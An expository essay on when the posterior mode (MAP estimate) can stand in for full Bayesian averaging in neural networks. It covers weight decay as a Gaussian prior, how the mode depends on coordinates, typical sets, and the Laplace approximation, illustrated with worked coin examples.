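# When the posterior mode can replace full Bayesian inference, and whether regularised SGD samples from the posterior

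## Posterior, mode and penalised loss: the basic quantities

Bayesian inference uses a probability distribution to express uncertainty about a model's parameters, such as the bias of a coin, the slope and intercept of a line, or the millions of connection weights in a neural network. Before seeing any data, the analyst spreads probability over the possible parameter settings. The analyst then uses the data to shift probability towards the settings that explain the data well. A full Bayesian prediction averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their updated probabilities.

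People who train large neural networks rarely do this. They search for one good setting and predict as if it were certain to be correct. Two arguments connect this practice with Bayesian inference. The first is that training finds the most probable setting, and that this setting is often an adequate substitute for the average. The second is that the randomness in the training algorithm makes it land on each setting roughly in proportion to that setting's probability. Distinguishing these claims requires a few definitions.

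### Prior, likelihood, posterior

Write $\theta$ for the parameters, $d$ for their number, and $D$ for the data, which consist of $N$ training examples. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the observed data if $\theta$ were the true setting. For independent examples it is a product with one factor per example. The prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution over settings before the data. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution after the data:

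$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta .$$

The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Dividing by this constant makes the posterior integrate to 1.

For a new observation $x_*$, the posterior predictive is the average

$$p(x_*\mid D)=\int p(x_*\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

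The alternatives each pick one setting. Maximum likelihood takes the setting under which the data are most probable, and the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate takes the point where the posterior density is highest, also called the posterior mode:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ML}}=\arg\max_\theta\, p(D\mid\theta),\qquad \theta_{\mathrm{MAP}}=\arg\max_\theta\,\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)\big].$$

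Either estimate $\hat\theta$ then yields a plug-in prediction, $p(x_*\mid\hat\theta)$, with no allowance for the chance that $\hat\theta$ is wrong.

*The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2020) calls MAP estimation "not at all Bayesian". MAP estimation uses a prior and Bayes' rule, but Wilson considers averaging over hypotheses the distinguishing mark of the Bayesian approach, and MAP estimation uses only one hypothesis. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes the same practice as a very crude approximation to that average, which replaces the whole posterior with an infinitely narrow spike at its mode. The second description is more useful here because it allows the approximation to be better or worse in different cases.

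### Why the average is expensive and the mode is not

The integral in the posterior predictive runs over all $d$ parameters at once, and for a neural network it has no closed-form solution. With two or three parameters, one can evaluate the integrand on a grid and add up the values, but Grosse's course notes, *Lecture 7*, point out that the work in such methods grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten grid points per parameter means $10^d$ evaluations, which is a million for six parameters, and Wilson gives 30 million as an example of $d$ for a modern network. The evidence is also an integral over this space, and *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for approximate Bayesian inference, describes it as usually intractable for deep networks. Sampling methods such as Markov chain Monte Carlo avoid the grid, and many also avoid the evidence, but they still have to explore an enormous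 space, and an exact step can require a pass through all the data.

Finding the mode requires neither integral. The evidence is the same for every $\theta$, so dividing by it does not change which $\theta$ maximises the posterior. Taking logarithms turns the product over examples into a sum, whose gradient a computer can calculate and follow uphill. Grosse describes MAP estimation as converting an integration problem into an optimisation problem.

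A neural network's posterior has many peaks, and *laplax* acknowledges that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning. In practice, "MAP estimate" often means the parameters at which training stopped. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), for instance, trains an image classifier for 50 passes through the data and treats the result as the MAP solution.

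### A coin, worked both ways

Let $\theta$ be the probability that a coin lands heads, and let the prior be uniform between 0 and 1. After three heads in three tosses the likelihood is $\theta^3$. Its integral from 0 to 1 is $1/4$, so the posterior density is $4\theta^3$. This density climbs all the way to $\theta=1$, and the plug-in prediction from the mode is therefore heads with probability 1. The average is

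$$\int_0^1 \theta\cdot 4\theta^3\,d\theta=\tfrac45=0.8 .$$

With $h$ heads in $N$ tosses, the posterior mode is $h/N$ and the posterior mean is $(h+1)/(N+2)$. For 300 heads in 400 tosses, they are 0.750 and 0.749. They never differ by more than $1/(N+2)$, so for the coin, the mode becomes a steadily better approximation to the mean as $N$ grows.

With three tosses the gap matters a good deal. If the fourth toss is tails, the plug-in prediction gave probability zero to an event that happened, so its log score, a standard measure of predictive quality, is minus infinity. Grosse uses a different prior, proportional to $\theta(1-\theta)$ and peaked at one half, which makes the plug-in prediction less extreme. The last two rows below show his results.

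| Prior and data | Maximum likelihood | MAP | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 3 heads in 3 tosses | 1 | 1 | 0.800 |
| Uniform, 300 heads in 400 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.749 |
| Hump at ½, 2 heads in 2 | 1 | 0.750 | 0.667 |
| Hump at ½, 55 heads in 100 | 0.550 | 0.549 | 0.548 |

The uniform prior does not change the mode, which coincides with maximum likelihood in the first two rows, but the average differs from both. Wilson makes the general point that flat priors leave the optimum unchanged but can change the average a great deal.

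The posterior average is not always closer to the truth than the mode. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attributes the average's advantage on small samples of a fair coin to the choice of prior, and notes that the advantage may not hold for an unfair coin. If a coin has heads on both sides, the mode equals the true probability of heads after one toss, while the average approaches it with more tosses but never reaches it.

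A draw from the posterior is distinct from both the mode and the posterior mean. Suppose we draw one value of $\theta$ from the density $4\theta^3$ and predict with it. The value will often be near 0.9, but one time in sixteen it falls below one half, and the prediction then favours tails. Over many draws the predictions average 0.8, but any single draw may be far from 0.8 and will practically never be the mode.

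The coin example cannot show a separate disagreement about spread, because the probability of heads fixes the spread of a single toss. Grosse's other example uses daily temperatures that follow a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and a known standard deviation of 5 degrees. Here the plug-in forecast, which uses the posterior mode, has the same centre as the Bayesian forecast but is overconfident. Its standard deviation is 5 degrees, while that of the Bayesian forecast is $\sqrt{25+s^2}$, where $s$ is the posterior standard deviation of the mean. Under a very broad prior, the Bayesian figure is about 7.1 degrees after one day's reading and 5.3 after seven.

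### Weight decay as a Gaussian prior

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, and $\theta$ denotes the weights. Each training example pairs an input $x_n$ with a desired output $y_n$. Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the desired ones. The usual losses are negative log likelihoods. Wilson lists as examples cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, and squared error, which corresponds up to scale to Gaussian noise on the outputs.

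Most training also includes weight decay, a pull of the weights towards zero. In its simplest form it adds a squared-norm penalty with coefficient $\alpha$ to the mean loss:

$$J(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

To see which prior this implies, multiply by $N$, which does not move the minimum. The first term becomes the full negative log likelihood and the penalty becomes $(N\alpha/2)\lVert\theta\rVert^2$. An independent Gaussian prior on each weight, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, has negative logarithm $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. The two expressions match when

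$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N\alpha}.$$

Minimising the penalised mean loss is therefore MAP estimation under a Gaussian prior of variance $1/(N\alpha)$. For example, *Adaptive Weight Decay for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) fixes $\alpha$ at 0.0005 in its experiments, which include CIFAR-10, a standard image-recognition dataset. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so $N\alpha=25$ and the prior has variance 0.04 and standard deviation 0.2.

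The factor $N$ is easy to omit because conventions differ. Taking the prior variance to be $1/\alpha$ gives 2,000 instead of 0.04, and a standard deviation of about 45 instead of 0.2. MacKay, in *Bayesian Non-Linear Modeling for the Prediction Competition*, sums the errors over the examples instead of averaging them, so his regularisation constant is the inverse of the prior variance, with no factor of $N$. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, use the mean loss, so they give each example a $1/N$ share of the log prior. With a plain squared-error loss, the conversion also depends on the noise variance.

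A fixed $\alpha$ also implies a different prior for each dataset size. Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024), in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 10 images to all 50,000 and tuned the regularisation separately for each. If they had kept $\alpha$ at 0.0005, the implied prior standard deviation would have been 0.2 on the full set, 1.4 on 1,000 images and 14 on 10. A prior is supposed to describe belief before seeing the data, so it should not widen because the dataset is smaller. Keeping the prior fixed requires $\alpha$ to be proportional to $1/N$.

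For locating the mode, $N$ matters only through this conversion. For anything that involves the width of the posterior it matters directly, since

$$p(\theta\mid D)\propto \exp\{-N\,J(\theta)\}.$$

Without the factor $N$, the same formula describes a distribution that has the same mode as the posterior but is much broader. Omitting $N$ therefore doesn't change the result of optimisation, but sampling from the posterior requires it.

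MacKay remarked that the probabilistic interpretation of training "adds little new at this stage". He was right about the training procedure, which produces the same weights whether the penalty is called a regulariser or a prior. The interpretation becomes useful when we ask what the discarded part of the posterior would have contributed.

### Stochastic gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its gradient, the direction of steepest increase, and taking a small step the other way. An exact gradient requires all $N$ examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead draws a random minibatch of $S$ examples at each step and uses the gradient on those alone. Harvey and colleagues used minibatches of 128, which on the full CIFAR-10 set makes about 390 steps per pass through the data. If $\hat g_S(\theta)$ is the minibatch gradient of the unpenalised loss and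 $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the step size, then one step with the penalty is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\varepsilon\big(\hat g_S(\theta)+\alpha\theta\big)=(1-\varepsilon\alpha)\,\theta-\varepsilon\,\hat g_S(\theta).$$

The right-hand form explains the name weight decay, because every step first shrinks all the weights by the fraction $\varepsilon\alpha$. Weight decay matches the squared-norm penalty exactly for this plain version of SGD. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019) states the match for SGD without momentum. Momentum is a common addition that carries part of each step into the next. There are also wider doubts about whether weight decay acts as a prior in practice.

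*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) distinguishes the prior from the distribution of SGD's random starting weights, though the two are easily confused. MAP estimation involves both, since the prior is part of the objective and the search starts from weights drawn from the starting distribution. Full Bayesian inference uses a prior but needs no starting point.

The minibatch gradient is correct on average but noisy, and the long-run effect of the noise depends on the learning rate. Mandt and colleagues explain that SGD settles at an optimum of the loss, possibly only a local one, if the learning rate shrinks towards zero on a suitable schedule, but that with a constant learning rate it moves towards an optimum and then keeps bouncing around near it. In the constant case, the weights have a stationary distribution, which describes how often they visit each region in the long run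 and may or may not resemble the posterior. Langevin dynamics adds noise of a prescribed size to make the two distributions agree, whereas ordinary SGD has only minibatch noise.

The first of two remaining questions is when the mode suffices. Wilson and Izmailov expect it to give almost the same predictions as the full average if the posterior is sharply peaked and the predictions hardly vary over the region where its probability lies. The coin after 400 tosses meets both conditions. It is much less clear whether a neural network does, because a typical application may have millions of examples but also millions of parameters, as Grosse observes.

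The second question is whether SGD finds the posterior mode, samples from the posterior, or does something else. Answering one question does not settle the other. Even if SGD sampled the posterior perfectly, a single training run would give only one draw, and one draw from a broad posterior can predict quite differently from both the mode and the posterior average.

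## What the mode represents: highest density is not most probability

Reducing a posterior to a single value is a decision, and decision theory judges it by its cost. Let a loss function $L(a,\theta)$ give the cost of reporting the value $a$ when the truth is $\theta$. The best report, called the Bayes estimate for that loss, minimises the posterior expected cost

$$\int L(a,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta .$$

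Setting the derivative of expected squared error with respect to $a$ to zero gives the posterior mean. For expected absolute error, the derivative is the probability below $a$ minus the probability above it, so the best report is the median, where the two are equal. For the coin that landed heads three times in three tosses, with posterior density $4\theta^3$, the mean is 0.8 and the median is 0.841. Neither loss gives the mode, which is 1.

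The usual justification of the mode uses a loss that is 0 when the report $a$ lies within a distance $r$ of the truth and 1 otherwise. The expected loss is then one minus the posterior probability of the ball of radius $r$ around $a$, so the best report is the centre of the most probable such ball. For small $r$, a ball's probability is roughly its volume times the density at its centre, which suggests that the best report approaches the point of highest density as $r$ shrinks.

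For the coin, the best window of half-width $r$ is centred at $1-r$, which tends to the mode at 1 as $r$ shrinks. With $r=0.1$ this window holds 59% of the posterior, and with $r=0.01$ it holds 8%. The mode is therefore the limit of a sequence of best guesses whose probability of being within $r$ of the true value falls to zero. Once $r$ is below 0.02, the loss also penalises an error of 0.02 as much as an error of 0.9, and it is hard to think of an application where that would be appropriate.

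### A posterior whose best estimates run away from the mode

This limit does not hold in general, though textbooks often present it as if it does. Bassett and Deride (2016) give a counterexample in *Maximum a Posteriori Estimators as a Limit of Bayes Estimators*, using a continuous density on the real line. The data carry no information about $\theta$, so the posterior equals the prior. Around zero the density is $1-\sqrt{|2\theta|}$, a sharp cusp that reaches height 1 and holds a third of the probability. The rest lies in a series of nearly flat-topped bumps, one at each positive integer $n$, with height $1-2^{-n}$ and width about $2^{-n}$. Successive bumps get taller and narrower, but none reaches height 1, so the only mode is zero.

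A window of total width 1/16 captures a probability of only 0.052 when centred at zero, because the density falls steeply on either side of the cusp. It captures 0.059 when centred on the fourth bump, which has height 15/16 and is about as wide as the window. If the window is half as wide, the fifth bump is best, and so on. As the window shrinks, the best estimate tends to infinity, while the mode stays at zero.

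The textbook argument fails because convergence at each point does not guarantee convergence of the maximum's location. As a ball shrinks, its probability divided by its volume converges to the density at almost every point, but the location where this ratio is largest need not converge to a mode. Bassett and Deride show that it is enough for the set of points where the density exceeds some level to be bounded and have a non-empty interior. The best estimates then have at least one limit point, and every limit point is a mode. Any single-peaked density, meaning one with convex upper level sets, meets this condition. The counterexample violates it because infinitely many bumps rise above any level below 1.

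A classifier trained with weight decay also meets the condition. Cross-entropy is never negative, so wherever the penalised loss $J$ is below a level $c$, the squared norm $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is at most $2c/\alpha$. Regions of high posterior density are therefore bounded, and they have nonempty interiors because $J$ is continuous. The limit therefore holds for such networks, and the doubtful part of the justification is the loss function it assumes.

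A mode is harder to define when the unknown is an entire function, as in many physics problems, because infinite-dimensional spaces have no ordinary volume against which to measure density. Lambley and Sullivan (2023), in *An Order-Theoretic Perspective on Modes and Maximum A Posteriori Estimation*, note that modes can instead be defined through the probabilities of shrinking balls, but that the literature contains several versions of this definition. *Classification of small-ball modes and MAP estimators* (2023) shows that these versions agree, under mild conditions, for distributions that have a density relative to a Gaussian.

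### The mode depends on the coordinates

Even where the limit holds, the balls are round only in one choice of coordinates. Instead of its probability of heads $\theta$, we could describe the coin by its log-odds $\varphi=\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. Both describe the same coins and the same beliefs, so a small interval must keep its probability under the change:

$$p_\varphi(\varphi)\,|d\varphi|=p_\theta(\theta)\,|d\theta|,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad p_\varphi(\varphi)=p_\theta(\theta)\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\varphi}\right| .$$

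The last factor is the Jacobian. With several parameters it is the absolute determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives. For log-odds it equals $\theta(1-\theta)$, so the posterior $4\theta^3$ becomes

$$p_\varphi=4\theta^4(1-\theta),$$

which is largest at $\theta=4/5$. The mode has moved from 1 to 0.8 without any new data or any change of belief.

The log density in the new coordinates is the old log density plus the log of the Jacobian, so the peak generally moves unless the Jacobian is constant, as it is for a change of units. With many tosses, the log posterior grows while the Jacobian stays the same, so the shift shrinks. This helps little when a network has more weights than training examples. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* that a suitable reparameterisation can make any parameter setting the mode.

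The posterior mean of a parameter also depends on the coordinates, because the average of the log-odds is not the log-odds of the average. The posterior predictive is the same in any coordinates, because it averages a prediction, and the prediction for a given coin doesn't depend on how we describe the coin. The table shows the results for three heads in three tosses, all converted back to a probability of heads.

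| Summary of the posterior | Computed in θ | Computed in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 1 | 0.800 |
| Mean | 0.800 | 0.862 |
| Median | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Posterior predictive | 0.800 | 0.800 |

The log-odds mode equals the posterior predictive here, and with a uniform prior it does so for any number of heads and tosses. A good choice of coordinates can thus make the mode a better substitute for the average. In *Choice of Basis for Laplace Approximation*, MacKay (1998) shows that for models whose parameters are probabilities, a Gaussian approximation around the mode can work better in a generalisation of log-odds than in the probabilities themselves.

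A finite list of hypotheses avoids this problem because each hypothesis has its own probability, which renaming does not change. The most probable hypothesis is also the Bayes estimate under a loss that penalises all wrong answers equally. A continuous parameter has probability zero at every point, so we have to compare the probabilities of small regions. Jermyn (2005) explains in *Invariant Bayesian estimation on manifolds* that maximising a density means finding the tiny volume element most likely to contain the true value, and that different coordinates define different volume elements.

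*Measuring Statistical Evidence* (2024) considers the problem subtle but says it disappears in any application once the analyst divides the parameter space into meaningful cells. That is right if the application fixes the cells, for instance because differences below one percentage point do not matter. Otherwise, choosing the cells amounts to choosing coordinates again. For the coin, the most probable cell is next to 1 if the cells have equal width in $\theta$, but near 0.8 if they are narrow and have equal width in log-odds.

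### Invariant versions and what they cost

Since the Jacobian moves the peak, one remedy is to divide the density by something that picks up the same Jacobian. Jermyn uses the Fisher information matrix $I(\theta)$, which measures how fast the predicted distribution of the data changes as the parameters change. The resulting estimate, which *A Hierarchical Bayesian Framework for Constructing Sparsity-inducing Priors* (2010) also recommends as a repair, is

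$$\theta_{\mathrm{inv}}=\arg\max_\theta\;\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}} .$$

A change of coordinates multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the maximum stays where it is. For the coin, $I(\theta)$ is proportional to $1/[\theta(1-\theta)]$, so the ratio is proportional to $\theta^{3.5}(1-\theta)^{0.5}$. It peaks at 0.875, which differs from both earlier modes.

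Invariance alone does not determine which estimate to use. *Relative belief inferences from decision theory* (2024) proposes basing estimates on how far the data change belief in each value. If we measure that change by the ratio of posterior to prior density, the Jacobians cancel again. But this ratio equals the likelihood divided by the evidence, so it is largest at the maximum likelihood estimate, 1, whatever the prior. Jermyn's estimate also reduces to maximum likelihood under Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to $\sqrt{\det I(\theta)}$ and is often used to express ignorance.

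For neural networks, Qiu and colleagues search for the most probable function instead of the most probable weights. Their objective subtracts a term from the log posterior:

$$\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\tfrac12\log\det M(\theta),\qquad M_{ij}(\theta)=\mathbb E_x\!\left[\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\frac{\partial f_\theta(x)}{\partial\theta_j}\right],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ is the model's output for input $x$. The extra term favours functions that change little when the parameters change. It removes the dependence on coordinates, but the analyst now has to choose the distribution of inputs over which $M$ is an average. In a synthetic regression problem whose prior and noise level matched the process that generated the data, this objective gave lower test error than ordinary MAP estimation across a wide range of sample sizes. When the assumed noise was ten times too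 large, it underfitted badly, while ordinary MAP estimation remained relatively stable.

Most neural networks also give the objective a useless optimum. Swapping two hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, and if the units have identical weights, it leaves the weights unchanged too. Qiu and colleagues prove that $M$ is singular at such points, so its determinant is zero and the objective is infinite there regardless of the data. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of $M$ removes the infinity. The computation needed for the determinant still grows with the square of the number of weights, so the team derived an approximation whose computation grows only linearly.

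That approximation reduced test error on seven of eight small regression datasets. For a network first trained on the large ImageNet collection and then adapted to CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy only from 96.3% to 96.4%. Calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 2.6% to 2.1%. Qiu and colleagues question whether the dependence on coordinates matters much in practice, because practitioners do not change coordinates during training and have developed their methods around the standard ones. The small gains on images support this view. If they are right, the success of ordinary MAP training is stronger evidence for the standard, well-tested coordinates than for modes in general.

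### Density and mass in many dimensions

Changing coordinates also shows where a distribution's probability lies. Jermyn takes a two-dimensional Gaussian density proportional to $e^{-(x^2+y^2)}$, which is highest at the origin. In polar coordinates, the same distribution has a density proportional to $r\,e^{-r^2}$, which is zero at the origin and highest at $r=1/\sqrt2$. The factor $r$ appears because a thin ring of a given width has more area when its radius is larger.

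In $d$ dimensions the factor is $r^{d-1}$, which near the centre grows faster than the density falls. The squared radius of a draw from a standard Gaussian is the sum of $d$ independent squared standard normal variables, so it has mean $d$ and variance $2d$. In a million dimensions, the squared radius therefore has mean 1,000,000 and standard deviation about 1,400, and the radius is about 1,000 with standard deviation about 0.7. A ball of radius 990 around the mode contains less than one part in $10^{43}$ of the probability.

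The mode is nevertheless by far the densest point. The log density falls by $r^2/2$ between the centre and radius $r$, or about 500,000 nats (units of natural logarithm) at radius 1,000, so the centre is about $e^{500{,}000}$ times as dense as the shell. The shell holds almost all the probability because it has so much more volume than the region near the mode. Statisticians call such a region the typical set. It is roughly the set of points whose log density is close to the average over random draws, and *The typical set and its relevance to Bayesian computation* (2020) describes this band as containing almost all draws.

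The height of a peak is therefore a poor guide to how much probability it holds. MacKay's *Hyperparameters* compares two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions that hold equal probability but differ in width by 1%. Their shells differ in radius by only 1%, but the peak of the narrower one is about 20,000 times higher. A search for the highest density would choose the narrower one, even though it holds no more probability. The same problem arises whenever a posterior has several modes of different widths.

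Starting a sampling algorithm at the mode can cause problems for related reasons. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo explores a distribution by proposing moves and accepting or rejecting them according to the density. *HMC fails when you initialize at the mode* (2024) uses simulations on a 10,000-dimensional Gaussian to confirm that the basic algorithm can get stuck when it starts at the mode, because every proposal has a much lower density. The default sampler in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian computation, avoids this by adapting its settings during a warm-up phase.

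### When an atypical parameter predicts badly

A contributor to the forum discussion *Concentration of measure and typical sets* calls the region around the mode "a terrible characterization of a distribution in high dimensions". That is correct as a description of where the parameters lie, but the mode may still be a reasonable basis for prediction, because prediction uses the parameters only through a few outputs. MacKay considers the locations of density maxima generally misleading, but he also argues that approximations should be judged by low-dimensional quantities such as a new observation.

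If the posterior is the million-dimensional Gaussian and the quantity to predict is a weighted sum of the parameters, $g\cdot\theta$, the mode predicts 0, which is exactly the posterior mean. A random draw from the shell is far more typical than the mode, but its prediction differs from that mean by about $\lVert g\rVert$. If the true parameters are distributed according to the posterior, the expected squared error of a prediction from one draw is $2\lVert g\rVert^2$, twice that of the prediction from the mode.

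A similar case is a two-class neural network that has seen no data and whose million weights have independent standard Gaussian priors. At the mode, all weights are zero, so the log-odds are zero for every input and each class gets probability one half. Reversing the signs of the output layer's weights reverses the log-odds, and the prior gives both versions equal density, so the average prediction is also one half. However, a typical network drawn from the prior may be far more confident about any particular input.

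For the mean squared parameter, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2/d$, the mode gives 0, but practically every draw gives a value very close to 1, and so does the average. Unlike the weighted sum, this quantity adds up a million tiny effects, one from each direction, that all have the same sign.

The general condition follows from the definition of the posterior predictive. Write $q(\theta)=p(x_*\mid\theta)$ for the probability that setting $\theta$ gives to a particular outcome. The plug-in prediction from the mode $\hat\theta$ is exact when

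$$q(\hat\theta)=\mathbb E\big[q(\theta)\mid D\big].$$

This equation contains neither the density at $\hat\theta$ nor the distance from $\hat\theta$ to the typical set. If $q(\theta)$ stays within $\delta$ of $q(\hat\theta)$ on a region that holds all but a fraction $\eta$ of the posterior, the error is at most $\delta+\eta$, even if $\hat\theta$ lies outside that region. Predictions can also vary widely and still average to the mode's prediction, as they did for the untrained network.

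An expansion around the mode shows how the equality can fail. When $q$ is close to quadratic over the bulk of the posterior,

$$\mathbb E[q(\theta)]-q(\hat\theta)\approx\nabla q(\hat\theta)\cdot\big(\mathbb E[\theta]-\hat\theta\big)+\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla^2q(\hat\theta)\,V\big),$$

where $V$ is the average of $(\theta-\hat\theta)(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top$ over the posterior. The first term is large when the posterior is lopsided in a direction that affects the prediction. The trace is large when the prediction curves in directions where the posterior is wide, or curves slightly the same way in very many directions.

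MacKay gives an example of a lopsided posterior. Four objects each have one unknown property, and noisy measurements with standard deviation 1 give 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8. The prior on each property is a Gaussian of unknown width, and he averages over that width before maximising. The mode then puts the properties at 2.8, −2.8, 2.4 and −2.4, which is reasonable. If four unmeasured objects are added, they carry no information about the first four, but the mode for the first four shrinks to 0.040, −0.040, 0.035 and −0.035. A Gaussian fitted there has error bars of only 0.11.

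The collapse comes from a spike of density where all eight properties are near zero. The spike gets sharper with each unmeasured object, but it contains little probability. MacKay's alternative averages over the properties first and then chooses the most probable width, and its estimates do not change when unmeasured objects are added. Weight decay with a fixed coefficient avoids this spike because it fixes the prior's width in advance.

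Curvature matters most often in classification, where a curved function turns log-odds into probabilities. Suppose that, for some input, the posterior distribution of the log-odds is Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and that the mode gives log-odds of 2. The plug-in probability of the favoured class is 0.88, but the posterior average is about 0.78. Both lead to the same choice of class, as they always do when the log-odds are distributed symmetrically around the mode's value. But the plug-in probability is too high, which matters when someone uses it to weigh risks or to decide whether to refer a case to a person. The size of the error depends on the width of the posterior, which can't be determined from the location of the mode.

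## The Gaussian approximation around the mode and when it holds

The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the mode, using the curvature of the log posterior there to estimate its width. This turns the integrals of Bayesian inference into formulas and lets us calculate how far a plug-in prediction lies from the posterior average.

The method is named after Pierre-Simon Laplace. In *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, Stigler (1986) calls the memoir the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, an old name for reasoning from data back to causes. One of the memoir's problems was to estimate the probability behind a series of binary outcomes, such as coin tosses. David MacKay brought the approximation to neural networks in two 1992 papers.

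### From a second-order expansion to a Gaussian

With weight decay the posterior is proportional to $\exp\{-NJ(\theta)\}$, where $J$ is the penalised mean loss. Near a mode $\hat\theta$, Taylor's theorem gives

$$J(\theta)=J(\hat\theta)+\nabla J(\hat\theta)\cdot(\theta-\hat\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top\nabla^2J(\hat\theta)\,(\theta-\hat\theta)+\dots$$

The gradient is zero at the mode, so the linear term vanishes. The matrix of second derivatives is $A+\alpha I$, where $A$ is the Hessian of the mean loss without the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. Dropping the cubic and higher terms and taking the exponential leaves a Gaussian:

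$$p(\theta\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1N\,(A+\alpha I)^{-1}.$$

Along an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $a$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N(a+\alpha)}$. If the data carry no information about that direction, $a$ is zero and the standard deviation is the prior's, $1/\sqrt{N\alpha}$.

For the coin with a uniform prior, the approximate variance is $\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/N$. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the approximate standard deviation is 0.02165 and the exact value is 0.02161. After three heads in three tosses the approximation fails, because the mode is at the edge of the allowed range and the posterior's slope there is not zero. It works again in log-odds, where the mode is an interior point.

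The same expansion gives the evidence. Along each eigenvector, the integral of the Gaussian is $\sqrt{2\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Multiplying over all $d$ directions produces a determinant:

$$p(D)\approx p(D\mid\hat\theta)\;p(\hat\theta)\,(2\pi)^{d/2}\det\!\big[N(A+\alpha I)\big]^{-1/2}.$$

For 300 heads in 400 tosses, the Gaussian approximation overestimates the evidence by 0.16%. For three heads in three tosses, the approximation calculated in log-odds gives 0.230, while the exact evidence is 0.25.

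In *Bayesian Interpolation*, MacKay used this formula to compare models and called everything after the likelihood the Occam factor. For a single parameter with a uniform prior, it is the ratio of the posterior width to the prior width, so it penalises models whose parameters need precise tuning. Suppose a coin lands heads 210 times in 400. A model with a free probability of heads includes the fair coin as a special case, so its maximum likelihood can never be lower than the fair coin's, and here it is 1.65 times as high. But its Occam factor is 0.063, so the evidence favours the fair coin by about ten to one.

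MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, applied the method to neural networks, with error bars on the weights and outputs. He found that the evidence correlated well with performance on new data when the models were well matched to the problem. He also used the evidence to set constants such as the weight-decay coefficient. This keeps a single value of each constant, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would average over all possible values. *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks* soon examined when this is legitimate.

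The matrix $\Sigma$ is the main obstacle in modern networks. With a million weights, it has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{18}$ operations. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (Duffield, Donatella and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual compromises, which are to build the matrix from products of first derivatives (an approximation to the Fisher information) and often to keep only its diagonal. A diagonal matrix stores only $d$ numbers, but it leaves out every correlation between weights.

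### When the posterior becomes Gaussian

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which the Gaussian becomes correct as data accumulate. Suppose the examples are independent draws from the model at some true parameter $\theta^*$, and let $I(\theta^*)$ now stand for the Fisher information in one example. Then, as $N$ grows,

$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(p(\theta\mid D),\ \mathcal N\big(\theta_{\mathrm{ML}},\,\tfrac1N I(\theta^*)^{-1}\big)\Big)\to0$$

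in probability. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

The Gaussian approximation improves as $N$ grows because the log posterior becomes nearly quadratic around the peak. At a distance $u/\sqrt N$ from the peak, the quadratic term is of order $u^2$, while the cubic term is of order $N(u/\sqrt N)^3=u^3/\sqrt N$, which tends to zero. The prior hardly varies over so small a region, so its effect also vanishes.

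The theorem requires a model that varies smoothly with its parameters, and its other conditions each rule out a specific failure. One of them, identifiability, requires different parameter values to predict different data. This condition fails if measurements have a Gaussian distribution with mean $\theta^2$, because $\theta$ and $-\theta$ predict the same data. Under a symmetric prior, the posterior then keeps two equal peaks however large $N$ becomes, and a Gaussian around one of them misses half the probability.

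The Fisher information matrix must also be invertible. If the mean is $\theta^3$ and the true value of $\theta$ is zero, the parameter is identifiable but the Fisher information there is zero. The posterior is then not Gaussian, and its width shrinks like $N^{-1/6}$, so after a million measurements it is about 0.1, compared with about 0.001 in a regular model. Neural networks have many parameter directions with zero Fisher information, which call for a different theory.

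The prior density must be positive and continuous at the true parameter value. If an analyst allows only probabilities of heads below one half and the true value is 0.75, the posterior concentrates just below one half, however many tosses are observed. The true value must also lie in the interior of the parameter space. For a coin with two heads, the posterior after $N$ tosses is $(N+1)\theta^N$, which approaches an exponential distribution with its peak at 1 and a width of order $1/N$.

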